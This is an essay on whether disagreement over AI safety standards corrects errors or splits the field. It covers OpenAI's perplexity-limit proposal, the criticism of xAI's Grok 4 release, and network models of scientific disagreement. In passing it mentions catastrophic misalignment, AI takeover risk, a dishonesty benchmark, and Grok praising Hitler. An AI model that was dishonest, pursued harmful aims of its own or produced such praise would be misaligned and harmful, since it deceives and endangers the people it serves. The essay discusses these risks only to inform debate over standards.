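# Disagreement over safety standards among AI researchers: does it correct errors or divide the field?

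## What safety standards are and how AI researchers argue about them

Safety standards in AI research are the shared rules and expectations, written or unwritten, about what makes research, testing, training or release acceptably safe. Few are settled. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that AI developers agree on common limits for training new models, and that nobody cross a limit until methods of monitoring AI behaviour had improved. The limits would be measured partly by "perplexity", a score for how well a model predicts text. The same day Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI's scores and those of its rival Anthropic are not comparable, because the two companies cut text into pieces of different sizes.

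Do these arguments find errors and improve the standards, or do they split the field into groups that ignore or distrust each other? They could do both, since a group can correct its own mistakes while researchers outside it distrust what it publishes.

The objection about perplexity is easy to check. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability *p* to each token that comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over all the tokens, so a lower score means better prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies' models predict a passage equally well, and −log *p* adds up to 100 for each. If the first company's software cuts the passage into 125 tokens and the second's cuts it into 150, the models score 0.80 and 0.67. Pachocki expects new and transformative capabilities to appear at roughly 0.68 to 0.70, so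 the first model would seem not to have reached that range and the second to have passed it. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion, but not the others that Pachocki conceded, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*: developers train and test on different data, and the score does not capture the large gains that models make by reasoning step by step before they answer.

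### Three kinds of standard

Pachocki's limit is a threshold for action, a level of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards, pause or stop. Publication and release rules cover what researchers publish and what companies make available. For example, a company releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) is expected to publish a "system card" on the model's abilities, limits and dangers. Testing methods are the agreed ways of finding out whether a model is dangerous, such as asking it for instructions to make a toxic compound and recording its response.

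A dispute about one kind of standard tends to become a dispute about another. A threshold is only as good as the test behind it, which is why a proposal about when to stop training led within hours to a dispute about tokens.

### Why researchers disagree

Disputes can be about facts, how much evidence is enough, values and priorities, or interests. Most involve more than one of these, so more data will help with some parts of a dispute but not others.

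Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, compare two guests of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series that often features AI researchers. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion-chatbot company Replika, holds that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman finds the growing presence of AI in human relationships worrying. A further trial could show that loneliness fell by more or less than Kuyda thinks, but no trial could resolve their disagreement. Huberman questions whether relief from an artificial partner is the good she set out to measure, and he does not dispute her measurements.

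Koçak and colleagues used several language models to extract chains of reasoning from the podcast's transcripts and identify where optimists and pessimists disagree. On existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity, only 11% of the root disagreements concerned values, while 40% concerned beliefs about causes, 26% forecasts and 19% current facts. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are typical. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually and whether a serious failure would be recoverable. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of AI researchers, and the study covers risk in general rather than particular standards. Still, the results give some hope that such disagreements can be resolved, since evidence can in principle correct a forecast.

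A safety standard has to be in force before developers build a far more capable model, but evidence about what that model will do is available only afterwards. People with the same data and the same fear of catastrophe can therefore still disagree about whether the developer must show that a model is safe or the critic must show that it is dangerous. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a split of this kind. Researchers have no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. Some insiders believe that they will find one, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

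Priorities divide people who agree that something could go badly wrong. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, fears that superintelligent AI built with present methods would end in catastrophe. LeCun names "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger. A rule that confined powerful models to a few supervised companies might reduce the danger that worries Scher and increase the one that worries LeCun. (LeCun also thinks the risk of an AI takeover overblown, so facts come into it as well.)

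OpenAI and Anthropic call for stricter safety rules while cheaper models, many of them Chinese, catch up with their products. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held" but still sees a conflict of interest. He may well be right, but a conflict of interest doesn't make a claim false. The arithmetic about tokens would be just as correct coming from an Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company. Interests are a reason to check a claim more carefully, particularly where outsiders cannot see the data. Some disclosures also go against a company's interests. Pachocki, for example, acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores gives competitors a clearer view of its position.

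### Who argues, and who decides

The perplexity dispute involved most of these participants. Pachocki wrote on his company's blog, and the first objection appeared on an online forum. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reported doubts from researchers at Google DeepMind and from Microsoft's AI chief. The researchers said that a low score does not prove accuracy, and the AI chief also said that the companies' scores are not directly comparable. Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions from the social network X in a newsletter post, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. One came from a poster whom he identifies with METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. The poster was unsure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing development but preferred it to counting computing power, since much recent progress seems to come from using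 that power more efficiently.

Academics also take part, usually through papers, as do government bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The wider public debate involves still more parties, and McQue (2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two sides in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR.

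Blogs and forums publish faster than journals. An objection that appeared on LessWrong within a day would have taken a journal months to print. But a company can ignore a forum post, whereas a journal editor can require an author to answer the referees.

A company also does not have to act on an argument it has lost. Companies write many of the standards that bind them and can rewrite them. These standards include their safety frameworks, the published policies that tie dangerous capabilities to safeguards. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on their safety practice, found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments while their models grew more powerful (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The US government has preferred a voluntary scheme,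 in which intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release, to an industry-wide mandate. Executives do not agree that outside constraint is necessary at all. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) found some of them bristling at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety alone. Persuading most of the field may therefore not change a company's rules, which can also change for reasons unrelated to its critics.

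### Four questions to ask of a case

It follows that a change of practice after a dispute is weak evidence that the dispute caused it. Error correction, in the sense that matters here, is a change to a claim or standard that follows from an objection and answers its content. Four questions help to tell it from a coincidence:

1. Did anyone make a specific objection?
2. Did the standard change?
3. Did the change answer the objection?
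4. Could an incident, a law or competition explain the change instead?

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Leading developers usually publish a card with a frontier model, and xAI had promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release without a card "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI criticised the missing card and the lack of information about dangerous capabilities. In a post quoted in Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, he wrote that he had hesitated to criticise a competitor, "but it's not about competition". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company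 had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

xAI later published a risk management framework and its first model card. The card met the critics' complaint only in its most literal form, and the framework drew further criticism. For misalignment, its criterion for deployment was that a model be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful aims of its own.

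It is unclear whether Marks and Barak's criticism influenced xAI. In the same month, an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler, to worldwide publicity, and xAI had apologised. Embarrassment, the promise made in Seoul or the example of its competitors could each have led the company to act without their criticism. More than one explanation may be true, since an incident can make people listen to a critic they had ignored. A company's own record of its reasons would be better evidence, as would a change that matches a detail only the critics had raised.

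### Signs of fragmentation, and the dispute over "AI safety"

A field is fragmented when groups within it stop engaging with each other's evidence or stop trusting it. The signs are objections that get no reply, findings that people dismiss because of who produced them, and rules that nobody could follow at the same time. A single unanswered objection proves little, because companies ignore posts for all sorts of reasons. xAI, for example, had not replied to AI Lab Watch when the criticism appeared. Loud disagreement is not a sign of fragmentation. In the podcast study, optimists' and pessimists' conclusions on existential risk flatly contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, so the speakers were at least disputing the same proposition. On AI and human relationships the figure was 26%, and most of the supposed opponents were making claims that one person could hold together.

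Researchers can also use the same words to mean different things. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) starts from a definition that few researchers would reject: work belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Yet many who profess this definition apply a narrower one. Under what Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with disasters that future systems might cause, and research on bias, privacy and misinformation becomes marginal. This is one source of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research. Under the Engineering Conception, work counts if it uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks, which excludes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power.

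Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to return to the broad definition. Their explanatory argument is strong. Most technical safety research uses experiments on existing models, and a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. Separating the two subjects would divide the study of a single mechanism. They also argue that the broad definition would reduce harm, by comparing three imaginary research communities, each with a different conception of safety. The community with the broad definition ranks projects purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, so it is almost certain to do best. Real researchers might not rank projects that way after adopting the definition, and someone who considers extinction far worse than every other harm will fund much the same work under any definition. The practical proposals, which include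 shared conferences and an end to separate "ethics" and "safety" teams in companies, do not depend on that comparison and would expose each group to the other's evidence.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, sees some use in the vagueness. He treats AI safety as a "boundary object", something that several communities share loosely and can cooperate around without agreeing on a definition. This is how President Biden's executive order on AI could put civil rights, labour disruption and biosecurity under one heading. But Wang also compares two policies that differ so much that a model could satisfy either and fail the other. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor later vetoed, was aimed at mass casualties and other critical harms, while the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is concerned with discrimination and ineffective systems.

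These two texts are still compatible, since a careful developer could meet both, but other uses of the word "safety" conflict. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* described in 2024 how Musk and his allies were redefining AI safety as the removal of guardrails on what a model may say, because they considered censorship the greater danger. Developers had added those guardrails in the name of safety, to limit bias, falsehood and hate speech, so a company cannot meet both definitions.

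## What philosophers and formal models predict about scientific disagreement

*On Liberty* (1859), by John Stuart Mill, gives the classic argument for letting dissenters speak. An opinion that the majority wants to silence may be true. It may be false and still contain some truth that the accepted opinion lacks. Even if it is wholly false, people who never have to answer it come to hold the accepted opinion as a prejudice, with little idea of the reasons for it.

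Mill was writing about opinion in general. An argument that dissent improves safety standards in AI needs four premises:

1. A standard may be wrong, however confident its supporters are.
2. Some researchers will develop an alternative, so that the mistake can come to light.
3. Supporters of the standard will change it when an objection is sound.
4. The corrections are worth more than dissent costs in time, confusion and delay.

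Few AI researchers would deny that their standards could be wrong. The rest of the argument is less secure.

### Why a field needs rival views, and what makes criticism work

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought that the failures of an accepted theory often become visible only when it is compared with an incompatible alternative, so a community with only one theory will tend to miss its anomalies (summarised in Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026, *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*). Somebody therefore has to work on the alternative, but sensible researchers may all choose not to.

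Philip Kitcher analysed this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten researchers want a reliable test for some dangerous ability in AI models, and that there are two ways to build one. If all ten work on the first approach, it has a 60% chance of success. If two of them switch to the second, the first has a 55% chance and the second has a 25% chance. The split raises the chance that at least one works from 60% to about 66%, provided the two approaches succeed or fail independently. But every researcher would judge the first approach more likely to work, and if they all act on that judgement, nobody tries the second.

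Kitcher's solution relies on ambition. If the credit goes to whoever succeeds, a researcher does better as one of two people on an approach with a 25% chance of success (12.5% each) than as one of eight on an approach with a 55% chance (about 7% each). Kevin Zollman objects in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that scientists can then benefit from pursuing a theory they believe is wrong, in the hope of a big reward. The solution also depends on who hands out the rewards. A researcher whose employer has already adopted one safety test may gain little by showing that a rival test is better.

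Helen Longino, in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), set out four conditions under which criticism improves what a community believes. The community needs recognised venues where critics can publish. It also needs uptake, which means that people's beliefs change over time in response to criticism. Its standards must be publicly recognised, so that a critic can show why an objection matters to the people she is addressing. Finally, it needs "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, which means that an argument's force should not depend on its author's power, although expertise may count.

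AI researchers have plenty of places to publish criticism, from journals to forums, but it gets much less response, since a company can ignore a forum post. Employees of the largest companies also have more authority than outsiders for reasons that have little to do with expertise, because they can see models and data that outsiders cannot.

Longino's requirement of shared standards causes the most trouble, because people in safety disputes often disagree about the standards themselves. But she thought standards could change, since people can criticise one by appealing to others that they hold constant for the time being. Two cases from the previous section fit this description. The critics of OpenAI's proposed perplexity limit relied on the principle that scores can only be compared in the same units, which nobody at OpenAI would reject. AI Lab Watch's objection to xAI's framework relied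 on the purpose xAI itself had given for its dishonesty benchmark, which was to guard against misalignment.

The dispute about the burden of proof is harder to settle. A researcher who wants developers to prove safety and one who wants critics to prove danger can each fully meet his own requirement without persuading the other. They could appeal to a more general standard, such as how regulators treat new drugs, but they may well disagree about whether AI models are like drugs. If Longino is right, criticism should correct measurement mistakes fairly quickly but make much slower progress on who has to prove what. Two groups that share no relevant standard can still bargain or appeal to a government, but they cannot correct each other.

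### Can dissent do harm?

Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015) that some dissent damages inquiry. Climate scientists had to spend time answering objections that had no scientific merit, and some became wary of stating their conclusions forcefully. Biddle and Leuschner's test for harmful dissent is based on inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. They consider dissent from a hypothesis harmful when four conditions all hold: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences, the dissenting research violates established scientific standards, the research protects producers from costs at the expense of risks to the public, and the producers and the public are largely different people.

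Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann replied, most fully in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), that such criteria do not reliably identify the dissent that deserves suppression. A critic's motives are hard to discover, and a critic with bad motives may be right. Scientists disagree about what their standards require, and good new work sometimes breaks an old rule. If a field discourages everyone who appears to meet the criteria, it will lose some useful critics, and others will keep quiet to be safe.

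Both sides of this debate can cite the tobacco industry. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, recall that the heads of major tobacco firms created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, supposedly to investigate the effects of smoking on health. The committee selectively shared misleading results to manipulate what people believed. It did real harm, but the people who received its results had little to distinguish it from any other source.

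In AI safety, the reply seems to me stronger than the original argument, at least for now. A company that disputes evidence of danger in its own model could easily meet three of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions, since the danger may be severe, excessive caution costs the company money, and the public would bear much of the harm. The remaining condition is that the dissent violates established standards, but AI research has few of these, so a rule against such dissent would mostly protect whichever standards came first.

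People often distrust a source without silencing it. Philosophers have used formal models to work out what happens to a community when its members hear less from each other or believe less of what they hear.

### Who hears about whose results

Zollman borrowed a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Its simulated scientists, or agents, choose between an established practice and a new one. Everyone knows how well the established practice works. The new practice is either slightly better or slightly worse, and nobody knows which. Each agent starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that it is better. The simulation then repeats the same steps:

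1. Each agent uses the practice that she thinks is better.
2. She observes how well it works.
3. She shares her result with her neighbours, the agents to whom she has a link.
4. Each agent updates her belief by Bayes' rule. She takes her odds that the new practice is better and multiplies them by how many times likelier the evidence would be if it were better than if it were worse.

The agents learn nothing from using the established practice, since they already know how well it works. If they all return to it, they stop collecting evidence about the new practice, so they can't correct their mistake if the new one is better.

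Zollman illustrates this with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who put the probability that a new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only C and D try it. The treatment is better, but both get a discouraging result, which had a probability of 0.4 if the treatment was better and 0.6 if it was worse. Two such results will occur together 16% of the time. After all four share what they know, their beliefs fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All of them now think the treatment is probably worse, so nobody ever tries it again. If D had not heard about C's result, her belief would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run another experiment.

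He then simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. In a "complete" network, every agent is linked to every other. In a "cycle", the agents sit in a ring and hear only from their two neighbours. A "wheel" is a cycle plus one agent whom everybody hears. At every size he tried, the cycle found the better practice most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. He also examined every possible network of three to six agents. Those with fewer links were generally more reliable, and in four of the five most reliable six-agent networks, removing any one link would have split the group in two.

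Sparse networks do well because a run of misleading results reaches only a few agents. Those agents give up, but the others continue to experiment, and their results eventually spread. Accurate results also spread more slowly in sparse networks, so when the complete network did reach the truth, it got there much sooner.

Zollman recommends limiting information only if the network stays connected, because agents who gave up on a theory must eventually hear from those who did not. Two groups that never hear from each other would lose the benefit, so this result does not support fragmentation.

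The cycle's advantage over the complete network also depends heavily on the settings. In Zollman's simulations, the established practice succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested a much wider range of settings. With ten agents who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the advantage was less than 2% when the new practice succeeded 51% of the time, and it had disappeared by 52.5%. Adding agents or trials per round also reduced the advantage. With 100 agents and Zollman's success rates, the cycle was right in every run and the complete network in 99.12%, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

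Sparse communication therefore helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are almost equally good. Some questions in AI safety may be like that. Even so, Rosenstock and colleagues think it odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it, and they suggest better remedies. Some researchers can keep testing an option that looks unpromising, out of stubbornness or a wish to explore, or the whole field can require more data before it gives an option up. Both prevent a premature decision while still letting everyone see all the results. Given these findings, Zollman's model offers little support to a company that wants to keep its safety tests secret.

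The need for transient diversity still holds across the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss. Borg, Frey and colleagues (2019), in *Theory-Choice, Transient Diversity and the Efficiency of Scientific Inquiry*, describe this as a period in which a community explores rival theories in parallel for long enough to identify the best one and converge on it. Both the exploration and the convergence matter. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that a community can preserve diversity either by limiting information or by starting with scientists who hold extreme beliefs. When he combined the two, the agents never agreed. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, argue that mechanisms that produce diversity can also do harm if they stop a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works.

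Nobody has a formula for how long a disagreement needs to last. In AI the time available may be short, because a reliable answer about how to test a model is of limited use if it arrives after developers have replaced the model. What the two sides do while they disagree is more informative than how long they disagree. The disagreement may still end in agreement if each side keeps testing its view and reading the other's results, but a long dispute in which neither side does so has stopped producing evidence.

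### When researchers distrust people who disagree with them

In Zollman's model, every agent believes every result she hears. O'Connor and Weatherall dropped that assumption, with the long dispute about Lyme disease in mind. Some doctors think the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics and that patients need long treatment. Most physicians think these patients have lasting damage from an earlier infection, or some other illness. Both groups want to relieve suffering and read the same articles. But mainstream physicians regard the others as quacks, the others think industry interests have influenced the mainstream research, and each group discounts the other's evidence.

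The model represents this as follows. Ian reports some evidence *E* to Jill, who is considering the hypothesis *H* that the new practice is better. Let *d* be the distance between their degrees of belief in *H*, and let *m* be the strength of Jill's mistrust. Before Ian spoke, she gave the evidence a probability P_i(E). Afterwards, her confidence that it is real is

P_f(E) = 1 − min(1, d·m) × (1 − P_i(E)).

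If Ian and Jill agree exactly, *d* is 0 and she is certain that the evidence is real. As *d*·*m* rises, her confidence falls, until at *d*·*m* = 1 it is back at P_i(E), as if Ian had said nothing. Jill then forms her new belief by Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence. It averages what she would believe if the evidence were real and what she would believe if it were not, and weights each by how likely she thinks it:

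P_f(H) = P_i(H|E) × P_f(E) + P_i(H|not E) × P_f(not E).

As long as *d*·*m* is no more than 1, the two formulas combine to give Jill's new belief as (1 − *d*·*m*) times the belief she would have reached with full trust, plus *d*·*m* times her old belief.

Suppose the new practice succeeds 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. Jill's belief that it is better is 0.4. Ian's is 0.8, and he reports 7 successes in 10 trials. That result is about 5.06 times as likely if the practice is better as if it is worse, because (0.6/0.4)⁷ × (0.4/0.6)³ = 1.5⁴. If Jill trusts Ian fully, her odds rise from 0.67 to about 3.4, and her belief rises from 0.4 to 0.77. If instead *m* = 2, the distance between their beliefs (*d* = 0.4) gives *d*·*m* = 0.8, and her belief rises only to 0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.47. If their beliefs were 0.5 or more apart, *d*·*m* would be at least 1, and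 her belief would stay at 0.4.

The difference between 0.77 and 0.47 matters more than it may appear to. At 0.77 Jill would adopt the new practice and begin to collect her own evidence. At 0.47 she continues with the old one and learns only what she is willing to accept from Ian. Suppose that he gets 7 successes in 10 again, and then again:

| | Ian's belief | Jill's belief | *d*·*m* |
|---|---|---|---|
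| At the start | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| After Ian's first result | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| After his second result | 0.99 | 0.49 | just over 1 |

Jill has moved in the right direction both times. But Ian's results have convinced him faster than they have convinced her, so the gap between their beliefs has grown, and she now ignores him. His third result leaves her at 0.49, just below the point at which she would have tried the practice herself.

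O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 agents, all linked to one another, and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. Without mistrust, every group reached a consensus. With mistrust, averaged over all the settings, 40% of runs ended in a true consensus, 10% in a false one and 50% in stable polarisation, with some agents sure of the truth and the rest permanently unpersuaded. These percentages depend on the settings O'Connor and Weatherall chose, so they are not forecasts. The more robust finding is that stronger mistrust increases polarisation and leaves more agents with false beliefs.

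Polarisation is stable only if agents completely ignore others whose beliefs are far enough from their own. If agents always take some notice of each other, as they do when *m* = 1, they eventually agree, but they take two or three times as long as they would with full trust. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) reports a similar delay in variations on the model. For a field that has to set standards before the next generation of models arrives, a long delay could do almost as much damage as a permanent split.

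No agent in these simulations is dishonest or biased. They all follow a reasonable rule, which is to be careful with data from anyone whose answer they think is wrong, because that person is probably less reliable. AI researchers may well apply the same rule to colleagues they consider reckless or alarmist. Surveys and publication records, unlike simulations, can show whether groups in the field really are separate.

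Mistrust may also spread from one subject to another. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) gave simulated agents several unrelated questions to answer at once, and made trust depend on agreement across all of them. The agents formed factions, and their beliefs on the different questions became correlated. In the same way, an AI researcher might discount a colleague's results on biased outputs because she disagrees with him about extinction risk. Correlated opinions are therefore only weak evidence of a common ideology or interest.

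Believing everybody equally is a bad remedy, as the tobacco committee shows. O'Connor and Weatherall discuss a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which one agent is permanently biased and produces misleading results. The community in that model does better if its members can learn to give that agent less weight. To decide whom to distrust, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest looking at the evidence and ignoring the person's beliefs. A scientist could become wary of a source whose results persistently differ from most other people's. This avoids Jill's trap, but it works only where enough people have run the same kind of test. If only the company that made a model can examine it, nobody else has results to compare with the company's.

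For Lyme disease, they propose that a neutral group review the evidence, since each side might trust reviewers whose beliefs are closer to its own than its opponents' are. Opponents could also design a study together. In the model, either step would help by narrowing the gap between the beliefs of the people presenting evidence and those of the people judging it.

### When researchers go along with their colleagues

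People sometimes change their minds without changing what they do. In Turkey in the early eighteenth century, the British physician Charles Maitland supervised a child's successful variolation, an early form of inoculation that used material from a smallpox sore. Back in England, he hesitated to perform it while other physicians were watching. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) uses his case to introduce a model in which agents trust each other's data completely but prefer to do what their neighbours do.

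An agent values practice A at the success rate she expects from it plus *k*(*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of her neighbours who used A and B in the last round and *k* is the strength of her wish to conform. She values B at the success rate she expects from it plus *k*(*b* − *a*). Suppose all five of her neighbours used A, she expects A to succeed 50% of the time and B 55%, and *k* is 0.01. Then she values A at 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 and B at 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50. She uses A although she correctly believes that B is better, so her neighbours never see the evidence that B would have produced.

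In random networks of ten agents, the group settled on the better of two practices in 96% of runs when *k*, the weight agents gave to conformity, was 0.0005, but in only 55% when *k* was 0.1. A group that cared only about conformity would be right about half the time by luck. With five options, luck would pick the best one only about 20% of the time. Agents with five options chose the best one 19% of the time at *k* = 0.5, compared with more than 88% without conformity.

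Agreement in behaviour also becomes a poor guide to what people think. When *k* was 1, everyone did the same thing in 99% of runs, but in only about 16% did everyone also believe in what they were doing. If AI researchers are like this, we can learn little about how many companies' staff think a safety test is good from the fact that every company uses it.

The shape of the network matters more in Weatherall and O'Connor's model than in Zollman's. They joined two close-knit groups by a single link. When the agents' wish to conform was strong enough, between 25% and 50% of these networks ended with the two groups committed to different practices. The agent at the end of the link could see the other group's results and came to believe them, but she did what her own group did, so the knowledge didn't spread to the rest of her group. A safety researcher with friends in a rival camp may be in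 a similar position.

Conformity did less damage when one option was clearly better, and it improved the results in a few special cases. In a complete network whose agents sometimes ignored their neighbours and experimented, the wish to conform helped by slowing everyone down and preserving some diversity. Weatherall and O'Connor warn that many of their detailed results change with the model's settings, but they are more confident that conformity generally makes a community less accurate.

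Conformity and mistrust also need different remedies. A neutral review would not have helped Maitland, because he was already convinced. He needed to be able to act on what he knew without losing his colleagues' respect.

### Sharing conclusions as well as data

The agents in these models share results, but real researchers also tell each other which theory they think the results support. Hallgren and colleagues tested whether this makes a difference. Their "pluralist" agents hold two theories at once, with beliefs about what each theory predicts and a separate degree of support for each against its rival. "Monist" agents have only a single set of estimates about the world.

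The theories come from eighteenth-century chemistry. Under the phlogiston theory, burning releases a substance called phlogiston, so a burnt solid should weigh less. Under the oxygen theory, burning takes in oxygen, so the solid should weigh more. In one experiment, eight agents observed only the gas absorbed during burning, and eight observed only the solid's weight, which increased. When the groups shared only their predictions under each theory, the gas observers came to favour the phlogiston theory and the weight observers the oxygen theory. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured the oxygen theory.

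Another experiment began with 24 agents who had seen evidence for phlogiston. The evidence then changed to favour oxygen, but only four agents received a clear signal of the change, while the other 20 received a very faint one. If the agents shared their support for the theories, the 20 switched to oxygen. Without this sharing, they did not switch within the simulation's 600 rounds. Sharing only predictions made the 20 slightly better at predicting, but slower to change theory than if nobody had shared anything.

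Hallgren and colleagues conclude that models of science need pluralist agents, but their comparison supports a narrower claim. A monist agent has no degree of support for a theory to share, so the experiments could hardly have favoured her on that point. They acknowledge that they have not conclusively shown that pluralism improves discovery. Both theories were available throughout, and no agent had to invent a theory or choose an experiment.

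The result is still useful because many publications about AI safety consist largely of test scores, which readers with different theories of how models behave can each fit to their own. It would help to know which theory the testers think the scores favour, and how strongly. The result is consistent with the conformity model, where agents went wrong because they followed their neighbours in order to fit in. In Hallgren and colleagues' model, an agent's support for a theory sums up evidence that others have not seen. When a company's whole safety team endorses the same conclusion, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether its members are conforming or summing up such evidence.

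### What the simulations leave out

Each of these formal models contains a true answer that the agents can observe, even if the observations are noisy. Some questions about safety standards are like that. For example, researchers can compare two tests for a hidden flaw by planting the flaw in several AI models and counting how often each test finds it. Other questions are quite different, because researchers cannot run repeated trials of a catastrophe, and if a precaution works, the disaster it prevented never appears in the data.

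Experiments in the models also carry little risk, since an agent who tries the worse practice loses a little and can go back. Agents who abandon the new practice stop learning about it, and a field that never releases a certain kind of AI model likewise does not learn what its release would have done. In Zollman's model, this is a reason to continue experimenting. It is a much weaker reason if one bad experiment could do irreversible harm. Because the simulations include no such experiments, they cannot show how much dissent a field should tolerate about the most dangerous AI models.

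Hallgren and colleagues also assume that all the agents agree on what the theories are and what their terms mean, and state that they have not modelled groups with incompatible vocabularies. AI researchers who define "safety" differently are a clear example of such groups.

Finally, the agents have the same values. They may disagree about which practice succeeds more often, but never about what counts as success, so the models assume the shared standards that Longino thought a community had to maintain. Philosophers have begun to relax this assumption, and *Networks and Values* (Korf and O'Connor 2024) applies network models to inquiry that values influence. In the models described here, however, Aaron Scher and Yann LeCun could disagree about how likely an AI takeover is, but not about whether it would be worse than a few companies controlling the technology.

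Rosenstock and colleagues regard models of this kind as descriptions of what might happen in a real community, which give people a reason to investigate whether it does. For AI safety, the models give reason to check whether researchers still read and test what their opponents publish, and whether they feel free to act on what they find.

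## What experiments on structured disagreement have found

O'Connor and Weatherall suggested that researchers who distrust each other's evidence could design a study together, which psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. The two sides learn to state each other's views fairly, often with a neutral moderator, and agree in advance on what evidence would change each side's view. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people predict the future, ran one on whether AI will destroy humanity. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

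### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In 2022 the institute had already run a broader experiment, asking specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting competitions, to discuss several threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander thought this was because many of the participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before and had a dozen other questions to deal with.

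Rosenberg and colleagues designed the 2023 study partly to test that explanation. They recruited 11 "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the earlier tournament and had given good reasons. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. That term covered extinction and any collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

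For eight weeks the two groups argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. Each call paired one sceptic with one concerned participant, who summarised each other's views and then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The sceptics also read essays making the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with concerned experts. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

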